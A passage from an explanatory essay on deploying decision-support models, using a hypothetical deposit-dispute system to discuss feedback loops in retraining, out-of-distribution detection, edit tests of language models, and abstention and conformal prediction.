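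This loop resembles the selective labels in bail data, because nobody records crime where no officer goes. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard discoveries in proportion to how often the software sends officers to an area. If 90% of patrols go to one area, they drop 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. In simulations this brought the patrols close to the right split, though it relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. The remedy wouldn't work for deposit disputes, because every dispute gets a label, and randomly discarding some of the decisions that followed a suggestion would leave the others just as wrong.

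### Models retrained on patients they affected

In medicine, a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, doctors may switch from treatment to palliative care, which aims at comfort. The patient may then die, and the prediction will look correct in the hospital's data.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used about 31,000 intensive-care records from 1996 to 2019 to simulate how a model's predictions enter the data it is retrained on. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's label from survival to death. When labels were left unchanged, a model retrained every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years, but it did worse when labels were changed. If doctors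 trusted every prediction, the share of survivors predicted to die kept growing, but it grew considerably more slowly if doctors were sceptical.

Retraining on only the past year was among the worst options, and keeping all the data was among the best, because the oldest labels were clean. In the deposit record, the oldest labels contain the mistake, so keeping them preserves the mistake. An operator therefore needs to know whether decisions made before the system was introduced were better than later ones.

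A follow-up, Adam, Chang and colleagues' *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), reports that a deteriorating model can look stable, or even seem to improve, when scored on the recorded labels. Software designed to find the corrupted labels did poorly, and none of the three methods tested beat chance on a set of credit data. Correcting a random half of the model's errors helped more than halving them with a stricter cut-off. The stricter cut-off removes only borderline errors, while random correction also catches some that the model made confidently.

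Both studies are simulations, and most of their results assume the worst case, in which every wrong prediction of death becomes a death. They also leave out the opposite problem, seen earlier in the pneumonia patients with asthma, where doctors act on a correct warning and the patient survives. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* shows that when a risk score already guides such interventions, the score that replaces it is miscalibrated.

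### The Home Office's visa-streaming tool

The UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), officers had to give red applications more scrutiny and justify any approval to a more senior colleague. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

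The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They alleged that it contained a feedback loop. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, whose applicants automatically received a red rating. It could add a nationality associated with many "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as overstaying. More red ratings would therefore lead to more refusals, which would help keep the nationality on the list. The claimants also argued that a red rating encouraged officers to look for reasons to refuse, and cited a 2017 inspection report that described the tool as a "de facto decision-making tool".

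The Home Office accepted much less than this. It confirmed that nationality was one of the factors, and agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020 and to disregard nationality while it redesigned the process. It denied that the tool was discriminatory. *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Euronews, 2020) reports that the Home Office told the press it had already been reviewing how the tool worked. No court ruled on the alleged loop.

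Red applications may have been weaker to begin with, so the gap between 99.5% and 48.59% doesn't prove the allegation. To separate the effect of the rating from the strength of the applications, the Home Office could have hidden the rating from officers in a random sample of cases. A list that officials updated from refusal statistics would be enough to create the loop, although UK Human Rights Blog compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions.

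### Decisions made without a suggestion

To break the loop, an operator must first know which decisions the system may have influenced. A log can record for each case whether the adjudicator saw a suggestion, what it was, and whether they saw it before deciding. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation that led researchers to recommend that hospitals similarly track the patients whom predictions affected. Such a log is easy to keep if it starts with the system's first case, but hard to reconstruct later. It also misses indirect influence, since an adjudicator who has seen the suggestion "landlord" beside 300 signed inventories may expect it beside the next one, even with the screen switched off.

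The log doesn't show what adjudicators would have decided without the suggestion. To find out, the operator can withhold it in a random share of cases, say 40 of the next 400. If adjudicators decide correctly without it, landlords will win about 16 of the 40, and between 10 and 22 in about 19 out of 20 such samples. If the suggestion were shown, landlords would win about 35 of the 40. The cases have to be chosen at random because adjudicators might otherwise leave out the suggestion only in disputes they find easy.

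The parties in those 40 disputes lose whatever speed and consistency the system offers. Adam and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that clinics wouldn't accept randomised decisions, because two similar patients might get different predictions. Withholding suggestions at random is milder, but a losing tenant could still object to it. In their 2022 paper, they propose that clinicians record their opinion both before and after seeing the prediction, for a random fraction of patients. Every patient then benefits from the model, but clinicians have extra work. An adjudicator who knows that a suggestion is coming may also put less thought into the first opinion.

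Unaided decisions can also be wrong. If adjudicators overlook wear and tear with or without the system, landlords will win about 85% of the 40 disputes, and the operator will learn only that the system isn't the cause. Experts would still have to decide a sample again to find the mistake.

Keeping some cases free of suggestions breaks the loop only if the developer treats them differently in training. If the 40 unaided decisions join the other 360, landlords' share of the new record is 83% and the suggestion stays the same. Training on the unaided decisions alone brings the share down to 40%, but discards nine-tenths of the new data. Burst pipes made up 2% of these disputes, so only one burst-pipe case would enter the training data for every 500 disputes decided. If the operator withholds suggestions more often for some kinds of dispute than for others, the developer also has to give more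 weight to unaided decisions from the kinds where they are rarer, as in the correction for bail data.

Excluding only the decisions that agree with the suggestion would be a mistake. At a follow rate of 80%, this would remove all 352 landlord wins from the new record and leave 48 tenant wins, so the next model would put a tenant's chance of winning close to 100%. Adam and colleagues had some success with a different rule, which discarded every new patient the model had predicted would die, whatever the outcome. It worked best of the remedies in their 2020 simulation, where the clean early data still contained real deaths. For the deposit disputes, it would discard all 400 new cases and leave the operator with the old 85%.

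### Appeals

Appeals can correct the loop from outside, if the operator changes the labels when a decision is overturned. Suppose a share *c* of the tenants who wrongly lose go on to win an appeal. The wrong suggestion then survives while

*a* × (1 − *c*) > 1/6

At a follow rate of 80%, appeals would have to reverse more than 79% of the wrong decisions before the suggestion changed. Few appeal systems come close to that rate. In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

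One appeal can achieve more if it changes how adjudicators decide later cases. A ruling that they must ask whether ordinary use caused the damage might lead them to stop following the suggestion in such disputes. If the follow rate falls below 1/6, the error will die out as new records replace old ones. But somebody has to bring the appeal, and it can take a long time. Judges sustained a loop of low sentences after *Kaye* without any software, and the High Court of Australia's criticism of those sentences came 31 years after that decision.

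## Can a misfit be detected in a single case?

Appeals and samples of cases decided a second time can show an operator that a system makes mistakes, but usually only after people have relied on it. An adjudicator deciding a single case needs a warning about that case. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to provide one by scoring how much the case differs from the training data. The system flags any case whose score passes a threshold the developer has chosen.

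### Scoring deposit disputes

Suppose the deposit record also includes each flat's monthly rent and the amount its landlord claimed. Claims average £1,500, with a standard deviation of £500 (about two-thirds of them lie within £500 of the average), and the largest is £3,000. Rents average £1,000, with a standard deviation of £250. Landlords of expensive flats tend to claim more, and the correlation between rent and claim is 0.8.

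The simplest detector flags a case when the model's *highest predicted probability*, the probability it assigns to the most likely outcome, is low. In this example, the model is a logistic formula in which each extra £500 claimed multiplies the landlord's odds by 0.9.

A second detector measures the *distance to the nearest past cases*, defined as the distance to the fifth-closest one. It measures each difference in standard deviations so that differences in rent and in claim are comparable.

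The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a case is from the average one, allowing for the way the fields vary together. If the claim is *a* standard deviations above its average, the rent is *b* above its own, and the correlation is *r*, then

*D* = √( (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²) )

A £2,500 claim is two standard deviations above average. If the flat's rent is £1,500, which is also two standard deviations above average, *D* is 2.1. If the rent is £750, which is one standard deviation below average, *D* is 4.8. When both fields follow bell curves, only about one past case in a hundred has a *D* above 3.

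The table compares five disputes. The landlord has a signed inventory and photographs in all but the second.

| Dispute | Highest probability | Fifth-nearest case | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim and rent | 85% | 0.1 | 0 |
| The same, inventory unsigned | 60% | 0.1 | 0 |
| £2,500 claim, £1,500 rent | 82% | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| £2,500 claim, £750 rent | 82% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| £20,000 claim, £1,000 rent | 90% | 34 | 62 |

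The £20,000 claim for a gutted kitchen is the least suspicious of the five by the first measure, because the formula multiplies the landlord's odds by 0.9 thirty-seven times and so gives the tenant a 90% chance of winning. That measure would first flag the dispute with an unsigned inventory, although the record has 300 of those. Both distances pick out the kitchen claim and the large claim on a cheap flat. Checking the range of each field separately would miss the claim on the flat, because the record contains claims of £2,500 and rents of £750, though hardly ever together.

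With a neural network, developers usually apply the Mahalanobis formula to the *features*, the numbers the network's layers compute on the way to its answer. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) reports that different kinds of unusual medical image are easiest to detect at different layers.

Another method is to compare separately trained models. Suppose a second model, trained on a different random sample of the record, multiplies the odds by 0.97 for each extra £500, where the first uses 0.9. At £2,500, the second model gives the landlord an 84% chance and the first gives 82%. At £20,000, they give 65% and 10%, because the record doesn't show how far the trend continues. Comparing models also helps explain an average prediction of 50%. If ten models all give 50%, past decisions were probably divided. If five give 90% and five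 give 10%, the record doesn't determine the answer. But models that share a design can share its faults. Ten decision trees, for example, would probably all give the kitchen claim the figure for claims just under £3,000.

Finally, the system can check whether the *neighbours' outcomes* agree. If landlords won 10 of the 20 closest cases, the record gives no clear answer, however similar those cases are to the new one. But agreement means little unless the neighbours are also close to the new case. Even if tenants won all 20 of the cases closest to the kitchen case, each still differs from it by at least £17,000.

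### Tests on intensive-care patients

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is the published test whose data most resembles a record of this kind. It compared 24 detectors on tables of hospital data from tens of thousands of intensive-care patients. It scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unusual patient as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows three detectors attached to one type of neural network, which predicted whether a patient would die in hospital.

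| Unusual patients | Highest probability | Nearest cases | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a different hospital dataset | 64% | 91% | 97% |
| From ethnic groups left out of the training | 51% | 59% | 58% |
| Aged 70 or under, after training on older patients | 47% | 50% | 52% |
| One value multiplied by 10 | 49% | 70% | 74% |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 17% | 88% | 91% |

The 17% means that the network was usually more confident about patients with an absurd value than about real ones. Hein and colleagues proved that this overconfidence occurs for inputs far from the training data. The distance methods caught most of the absurd values but barely detected the change of age group. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that the two groups of patients may overlap, which would leave little to detect. That explanation doesn't apply to values multiplied by ten, which are plainly wrong.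 The best detector of those values, which compares the density of cases around a patient with the density around that patient's neighbours, reached 84%.

### Stating where a model may be used

Chemists who predict whether a molecule is toxic use this kind of check in practice. They call the set of molecules for which a model may be used its *applicability domain*. According to *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020), applicability domains drew particular attention because of REACH, the European rules on registering chemicals, which stress that predictions must be reliable. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a software library with 11 ways to define the domain, from a range check on each field to limits on the distance from the training molecules.

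The chemists' definition is more practical than "unlike the training data" because a developer can test it. In *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024), a good measure rises as the model's expected accuracy falls. *ToxicBlend* (2018) found that predictions got worse as the average distance to the five nearest training molecules grew. *ToxLens* (2026) sorted test molecules into four groups by their similarity to the training set. The AUROC, the chance that a toxic molecule scores higher than a harmless one, was 0.77 in the least similar group and 0.86 in the most similar, and calibration also improved with similarity.

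These are averages over many kinds of toxicity. For one kind, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 as similarity increased, while for another it hardly changed. *ToxLens* therefore advises against using similarity as a rule for individual molecules, and *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) acknowledges that every such boundary is approximate.

The operator of the deposit system could publish a similar statement, for example that the system is for claims of up to £3,000 on tenancies that began after the last rule change. A written statement can also exclude disputes that cannot be identified from any field, such as those over water from another flat. The American Arbitration Association's limit to two-party cases decided on documents is a statement of this kind. Someone then has to read the file to see whether the exclusion applies.

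### Two disputes with the same input

Every detector described so far calculates a score from the recorded fields. The burst-pipe dispute has the same entries in those fields as an ordinary dispute, so any such calculation gives both the same score, even with a better formula or a larger record.

Prashant and Ribeiro (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, give the general form. If *z* is a hidden fact, then

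P(*y*|*x*) = average of P(*y*|*x*, *z*) over the values of *z*

where each value of *z* counts according to how common it is among cases with recorded facts *x*. The landlord's 85% is such an average, taken over disputes with and without a burst pipe, and nothing in *x* shows which kind this one is. Prashant and Ribeiro are concerned with what happens when the hidden fact becomes more or less common. Their remedy needs an additional variable, and the deposit record has none to offer.

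### When a detector can learn its job

Even if the recorded facts do differ, the developer has to build the detector from ordinary cases alone, because nobody can collect examples of unexpected cases in advance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in several settings no method can learn to detect misfits reliably this way, and identifies conditions under which one can. It extends a 2022 paper by Fang and co-authors.

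*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) explains why detection is difficult. If ordinary and unusual cases can have the same recorded facts, perfect detection is impossible. Even if they never do, any record has gaps, and a gap may be either a place where no ordinary case has happened to fall yet or a place where the unusual cases lie. Without further assumptions, no number of past cases is enough to tell which it is. This result disproved a conjecture in the 2022 paper.

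It helps to assume that unusual cases lie at least a minimum distance from ordinary ones. Suppose no unusual claim lies within £100 of an ordinary one. Then every claim within £100 of a past ordinary claim must be ordinary, and the detector can flag everything else. It will catch every unusual claim, and its false alarms will dwindle toward zero as the record grows. If ordinary claims also fall within a range of known width, the developer can work out in advance how many past cases are enough. Assuming that the frequency of cases changes smoothly from one value to the next can also help.

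Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and the usual tests have properties that make detection possible. That is a fair reply to the claim that detection is hopeless, but a record of ordinary cases can't confirm that the next strange case will be any distance from them, and the burst-pipe dispute is at distance zero from an ordinary one.

### What the scores measure

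Even when unusual inputs look different, a detector may measure the wrong difference. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's question of whether an input comes from a different population from the training data. When a model gives even its top label a low probability, that shows only uncertainty about which of its known labels to choose. A large Mahalanobis distance shows that the input's features are far from the usual ones, but the network learned those features for another purpose. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may label a dog as a truck with high confidence, because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from either.

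In one experiment, Li and colleagues used images of dogs as the unusual cases for a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped. In another experiment, they estimated the best score the features allowed by training a classifier on examples of both ordinary and unusual images, though no real detector would have both. Even with the largest network, more than 5% error remained in the hardest comparison. Detectors based on the network's confidence did worse, accepting more than 60% of unusual images on average when they accepted 95% of ordinary ones.

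The usual repairs also have problems. Comparing several models becomes less useful as the record grows, because models trained on more data agree more, even about inputs unlike anything in that data. Training a network to be unsure about some odd images helped it detect many others, but lowered its accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures by more than ten points. Li and colleagues also tried adding a label for "something else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

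Nor is it enough to estimate how rare an input is. The odds that a case is unusual depend on a ratio:

P(*x* | unusual) / P(*x* | ordinary)

Judging whether a single case is a misfit requires comparing how likely it would be among misfits with how likely it would be among ordinary cases. A model of the ordinary cases gives only the second figure. In the deposit record, a £100 claim is rarer than a £2,500 one, but if most of the disputes that don't fit involve large sums, the £2,500 claim deserves more suspicion.

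This argument is strongest against the idea that a detector will recognise anything new. It matters less for finding where a model's suggestions become unreliable, since the chemists can test their distance measures against accuracy without settling which population a molecule came from. Most of the evidence also comes from images, and Li and colleagues accept that larger networks trained on more varied data do better. But the problem with the dogs has a close parallel in law, because training a model to predict who wins from the paperwork doesn't require it to learn features that separate a burst pipe from a spilt drink.

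### Rare cases and false alarms

A good detector still raises mostly false alarms if the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 disputes are unusual, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%

If 1% of disputes were unusual and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary ones, an adjudicator would have to look into about six flagged disputes to find one that is really unusual. If 10% were unusual, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At 1%, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to below 1% for half the alarms to be correct, and a stricter threshold normally misses more of the unusual disputes.

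A 95% catch rate is also optimistic. If the detector did only as well as the confidence-based detectors did on images, it would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 unusual disputes with the same 495 false alarms, and fewer than 8% of its alarms would be correct. An unusual dispute also may not need a different outcome, since the landlord with the gutted kitchen, for example, may deserve to win.

The absence of an alarm is more reliable than an alarm, because only 5 of the 9,410 disputes without one are unusual. It is good evidence that a dispute isn't unusual in the way the detector measures, but no evidence about things the detector doesn't measure, such as burst pipes.

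### Checking the whole file

A check for differences that matter has to start with the papers in the file, because the fields leave things out. A language model could list the facts in the file, look for a counterpart to each in the retrieved decisions, and flag those that have none. If none of the 20 retrieved decisions mentions water, it would flag the tenant's e-mail about the pipe. It would also flag irrelevant facts, such as the name of the tenant's cat. Every file contains facts that no other file has, so the hard step is picking out the ones that could change the outcome.

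The closest evidence on that step is discouraging. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could list the differences between two cases but usually failed to identify all the significant ones. The researchers suspect that ordinary legal prose can hide this weakness, because a model may adapt an analysis it has already seen instead of working one out. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of judicial tasks, is closer to real use. In one of its tasks, a model must separate the relevant cases in a retrieved set from those that are only superficially similar.

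No published test of the full check appears to exist, in law or in medicine. Such a test would give a model a complete file and the retrieved decisions, and count how often it finds a decisive fact in the file that is absent from all of those decisions. An operator could run one on old disputes by mixing the eight files with burst pipes into several hundred ordinary ones and removing every decision about water from the search. The operator would then count how often the model flags a burst pipe and how often it flags an irrelevant detail, such as a cat.

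A program can also test whether any past decision forces the outcome. If the system suggests "landlord" and no past decision forces that result, the adjudicator learns that the suggestion rests on a tendency in the record, not on a case that a landlord won on weaker facts. The deposit record contains contradictory decisions that force both outcomes in every dispute, so the operator would have to clean it up first. A person or a language model must also list the factors in the new file correctly.

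### Changing one fact

In an edit test, a tester changes one fact and checks whether the suggestion changes, which doesn't require a list of factors. GPT-5.2 often failed these tests in the Chinese criminal cases described earlier, and newer work on smaller models shows that a good score can be misleading.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. In each pair, the facts of one case support a charge, and the other case changes one decisive condition so that the charge fails. They also took 270 cases from two other collections and wrote four versions of each. Two versions contained enough evidence for the charge, a third left out the decisive evidence, and the fourth contained only the accusation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrongly upheld the charge in 85% of the versions without enough evidence from one collection and 63% of those from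 the other. It rejected the charge in fewer than 4% of the versions with enough evidence.

Training on the pairs raised Qwen's macro-F1 from 71 to 99 on pairs it hadn't seen, but it also raised the share of charges Qwen wrongly upheld on the inadequate versions from the other two collections, to 94% and 97%. Most likely, the model had learned a shortcut. It recognised how the edited cases were written, and the new ones were written differently. An operator who tests with the same kind of edits that the developer trained on could therefore give a nearly perfect score to a system that accepts a bare accusation.

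Wang and colleagues' method adjusts a small part of the model while penalising changes to verdicts that were already right. After this training, the model still upheld 46% and 50% of the inadequate charges and rejected about 14% of the adequate ones. The benchmark doesn't reflect the ordinary mix of criminal cases, and much larger models may do better.

A second model can also be told to look for reasons to doubt a suggested outcome. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) adds a language model that acts as a defence lawyer and disputes the assumptions behind a guilty verdict. Wang and colleagues tried this method on their pairs with another small model, GLM-4-9B. It upheld only 8% of the unsupported charges, but it also rejected 56% of the supported ones. If a checker objects to nearly every case, it will flag the misfits, but the adjudicator will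 have no reason to take those objections more seriously than the rest.

Editing the records gave better results in a medical test. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B estimate the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they made the breathing measurements worse, the estimate rose at least 97% of the time. When they made them better, it fell 87–92% of the time, and neutral information had no effect. Yet on the unedited records, the model's AUROC was only 54.5%, where 50% is chance level. Zeng and Zhang had matched the patients with and without ventilators by age, sex and care unit, which made the task harder, but the results show that a model can adjust its estimates in the right direction even when its original estimates are poor.

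Zeng and Zhang then changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points. Telling the model to consider the evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on the earlier figure, didn't make it reliable. Someone using a language model to check a suggestion should therefore have it read the file before giving it the 85%.

Edits can also test whether the reasons given in a draft affected its result. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) replaces the name of the precedent in a legal question with "Doe v. Roe", leaves the rest of the text alone, and records whether the model's answer changes. Another version keeps the facts but changes which article of the human rights convention the question asks about. Two articles can lead to the same result, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove a fault. The clearest evidence comes from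 cases where the correct answers differ. For facts that should make no difference, such as a party's sex, *LLMs on Trial* (2025) submits each version in a separate query so that the model can't compare them and adjust its answers to match.

In a live dispute, an operator could find out what to ask by editing the tenant's statement and checking whether the system's suggestion changes. A program could work through a list of facts that have decided past disputes, adding one at a time, such as "a pipe burst in the flat upstairs". If an added fact changes the suggestion and the papers don't show whether it is true, the adjudicator asks the tenant. If the system works from a table, the program can edit only the recorded fields. This method seems to be untested on real disputes, and it would cover only the facts that somebody thought to list.

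## When should the system withhold its suggestion?

An operator can set the system to give no suggestion in some cases, leaving the adjudicator to decide them unaided. Researchers call this *abstention*. The share of cases in which the system gives a suggestion is its *answer rate*. An unaided decision takes longer and loses any consistency the suggestion would have brought, so the operator needs a way to choose which suggestions to withhold.

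### Chow's rule

The basic rule comes from Chi-Keung Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. The system should withhold a suggestion when

chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a wrong suggestion costs £200 on average and an unaided decision costs an extra £40. The system should withhold any suggestion with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. For a signed inventory with photographs, that chance is 15% and the expected cost is £30, so the system suggests "landlord". With no inventory, the expected cost is £20 and it suggests "tenant". With an unsigned inventory, the expected cost is £80, so it withholds its suggestion in all 300 of those disputes. In the other 700, its suggestion fails to match the decision 90 times, or 13%, compared with 21% when it answered all 1,000.

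One kind of error may cost more than the other. Wrongly favouring a landlord might cost £400, because tenants need the money for their next deposit. The expected cost of suggesting "landlord" for a signed inventory would then be £60, and the system should withhold that suggestion too. Saka (2026) makes this argument for human rights cases in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* and sets a separate threshold for each outcome.

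Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, but the estimate has to fall on the right side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule isn't appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data. Chow's rule would let through the logistic formula's 90% estimate for the tenant in the gutted-kitchen dispute, although the record contains no claim of that size.

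### Which errors abstention removes

Developers can also choose the threshold by testing. Suppose a system makes 150 errors in 1,000 test cases. The developer withholds the 200 least confident suggestions, which include 70 of the errors. That leaves 80 errors in 800 cases, so the error rate falls from 15% to 10%. Adjudicators must now decide 200 cases unaided, including 130 in which the suggestion was right.

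At the costs above, withholding the first 200 suggestions saves £14,000 in error costs and adds £8,000 in review costs, assuming adjudicators decide the withheld cases correctly. If the next 200 suggestions contain only 25 errors, withholding them saves £5,000 and adds another £8,000 in review costs, so the developer should stop at the first 200.

Some of the 80 remaining errors may come from unrecorded facts. The system gives the eight burst-pipe disputes the same 85% confidence as the other 392 disputes with a signed inventory and photographs. Any confidence threshold would show the suggestions for all 400 or for none, so the adjudicators would have to decide the other 392 unaided to catch those eight.

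Abstention is no better at catching mistakes that adjudicators share, such as overlooking wear and tear, because those mistakes made the system more confident in suggesting "landlord".

### Abstention on legal tasks

In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied abstention on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained language models on cases up to 2016 and tested them on cases from 2017 to 2019. The larger version of one model was more accurate than the smaller one but tended to be overconfident on the harder tasks. Confidence scores were more useful when the researchers ran each case through a model several times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and combined the answers. This takes much more computing than using the model's highest probability as the confidence score.

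Demir also tested four "decision models", language models adapted to return a probability for each option instead of text. When the right answer was missing, the most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong option 30% of the time, compared with 38% for the best text-generating model. But Jev also chose "none of these" for 26% of the items that had a right answer.

Combining two models worked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong answer in 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong answers fell to 9.4% of items, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the second model is worth using if a wrong answer is at least about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no measurement of that ratio in legal research. If a wrong answer were 10 times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models would be to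 send more than half of the items to a person.

### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule works only as well as the model's probabilities. *Conformal prediction* instead sets the threshold from the model's results on past cases, and its guarantee holds even if those probabilities are wrong. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure.

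The operator first holds back some past cases from training, say 99 deposit disputes. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave a landlord with a signed inventory and photographs an 85% chance of winning, the case scores 0.15 if the landlord won and 0.85 if the landlord lost. The table lists all 99 scores in order.

| Landlord's evidence and the winner | Score | Disputes | Running total |
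|---|---|---|---|
| No inventory, tenant won | 0.10 | 27 | 27 |
| Signed, with photographs, landlord won | 0.15 | 33 | 60 |
| Inventory only, tenant won | 0.40 | 18 | 78 |
| Inventory only, landlord won | 0.60 | 12 | 90 |
| Signed, with photographs, tenant won | 0.85 | 6 | 96 |
| No inventory, landlord won | 0.90 | 3 | 99 |

For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, here 0.60. (With *n* held-back cases, it is the score in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.) For a new dispute, the system scores each possible outcome and outputs every one that scores 0.60 or less. Only "landlord" passes when there is a signed inventory and photographs, and only "tenant" passes when there is no inventory. When the inventory is unsigned, both pass, so the system makes no single suggestion and leaves the dispute to the adjudicator.

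This set of outcomes is guaranteed to include the actual one in at least 90% of new cases. The proof ranks the new dispute's score among the 99 old ones, from lowest to highest. If the new dispute is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In the first 90, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the actual outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

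The 90% target applies to all the sets together, so single suggestions can be right less often. On the original record, the method's sets include the actual outcome in 910 of the 1,000 disputes, but 300 of those sets contain both outcomes and so can't be wrong. Of the 700 single suggestions, 610 match the decision, which is 87%. A system can also meet its target while giving few single suggestions. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the sets included the actual outcome nearly 90% of the time, but 73% of them contained both outcomes.

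The cut-off withholds the same 300 suggestions as Chow's rule. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) also found little difference between conformal sets and simple thresholds when several language models debated test questions. Conformal sets flagged 82% of the wrong answers that all the models agreed on, and simple confidence thresholds flagged 79–80%. On law questions, conformal sets resolved only 6% and left the rest to people.

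Sometimes no outcome passes the cut-off, and the system returns an empty set. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sends such cases to a person and treats them as a sign of something atypical. With the scores used here, it would be a mistake to read an empty set that way. If the cut-off were 0.12, an ordinary dispute over a signed inventory would get an empty set, because neither outcome reaches 88%, while the gutted kitchen, which is atypical, would get the single suggestion "tenant" at 90%.

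If a case can end in more than two ways, a set of several possible outcomes may still help. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that someone on probation will be arrested for either a minor or a serious offence. An official who only needs to know whether to expect an arrest can use that forecast.

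### Choosing which human rights cases to answer

Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested conformal abstention on 1,000 human rights cases, in 89.8% of which the court had found a violation. The standard version answered 29% of the cases and was right in 86% of those, less than the 89.8% a program would score on the whole set by always answering "violation". It withheld its suggestion in the other 71% of cases, which contained 72% of the errors, about what withholding suggestions at random would achieve.

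A tuned version with separate thresholds for the two outcomes answered only 14% of cases and was right in 96.8% of those. Saka also set a minimum accuracy for each outcome and checked it on 200 random divisions of the data. Accuracy fell below the minimum in 1.5% of the divisions for violations and in 46% for cases with no violation, which were too few to set the threshold reliably. This guarantee would be of little use to an institution that mostly wants help with the rarer outcome.

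### When new cases differ from the held-back ones

The proof assumes that the old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails when the cases change.

In the hard winter described earlier, burst pipes cut landlords' wins from 340 to 260 in every 400 disputes with a signed inventory and photographs. The inputs look the same, so the system gives the same sets, but those sets now include the actual outcome in only 83% of all disputes. The single suggestions are right 76% of the time.

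A change can also be harmless. The new rule on unsigned inventories reverses many outcomes, but the system was already withholding its suggestion in disputes over them, so 91% of its sets still include the actual outcome.

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect kidney disease in patients from one hospital. Each model gave a set of possible answers, which was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included the right answer 80–98% of the time for other patients from that hospital, but only 21–25% of the time for 97 patients from another hospital. The test was deliberately harsh. Only 24% of the new patients had the disease, compared with 62.5% of the original ones, and Eniolade had to fill in seven of the 24 inputs with typical values. Still, one model never abstained. It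 gave each new patient a single answer and was right 24% of the time, the same score it would have got by diagnosing everyone with kidney disease.

The failure was milder in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, which tested a system on images from different devices. The share of sets of suggested diagnoses that included the right one fell from 90% to 84%. The system also withheld its answer more often, answering 12% of cases instead of 32%. It was right in 93% of the cases it answered, down from 98%.

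### When the average hides a failure

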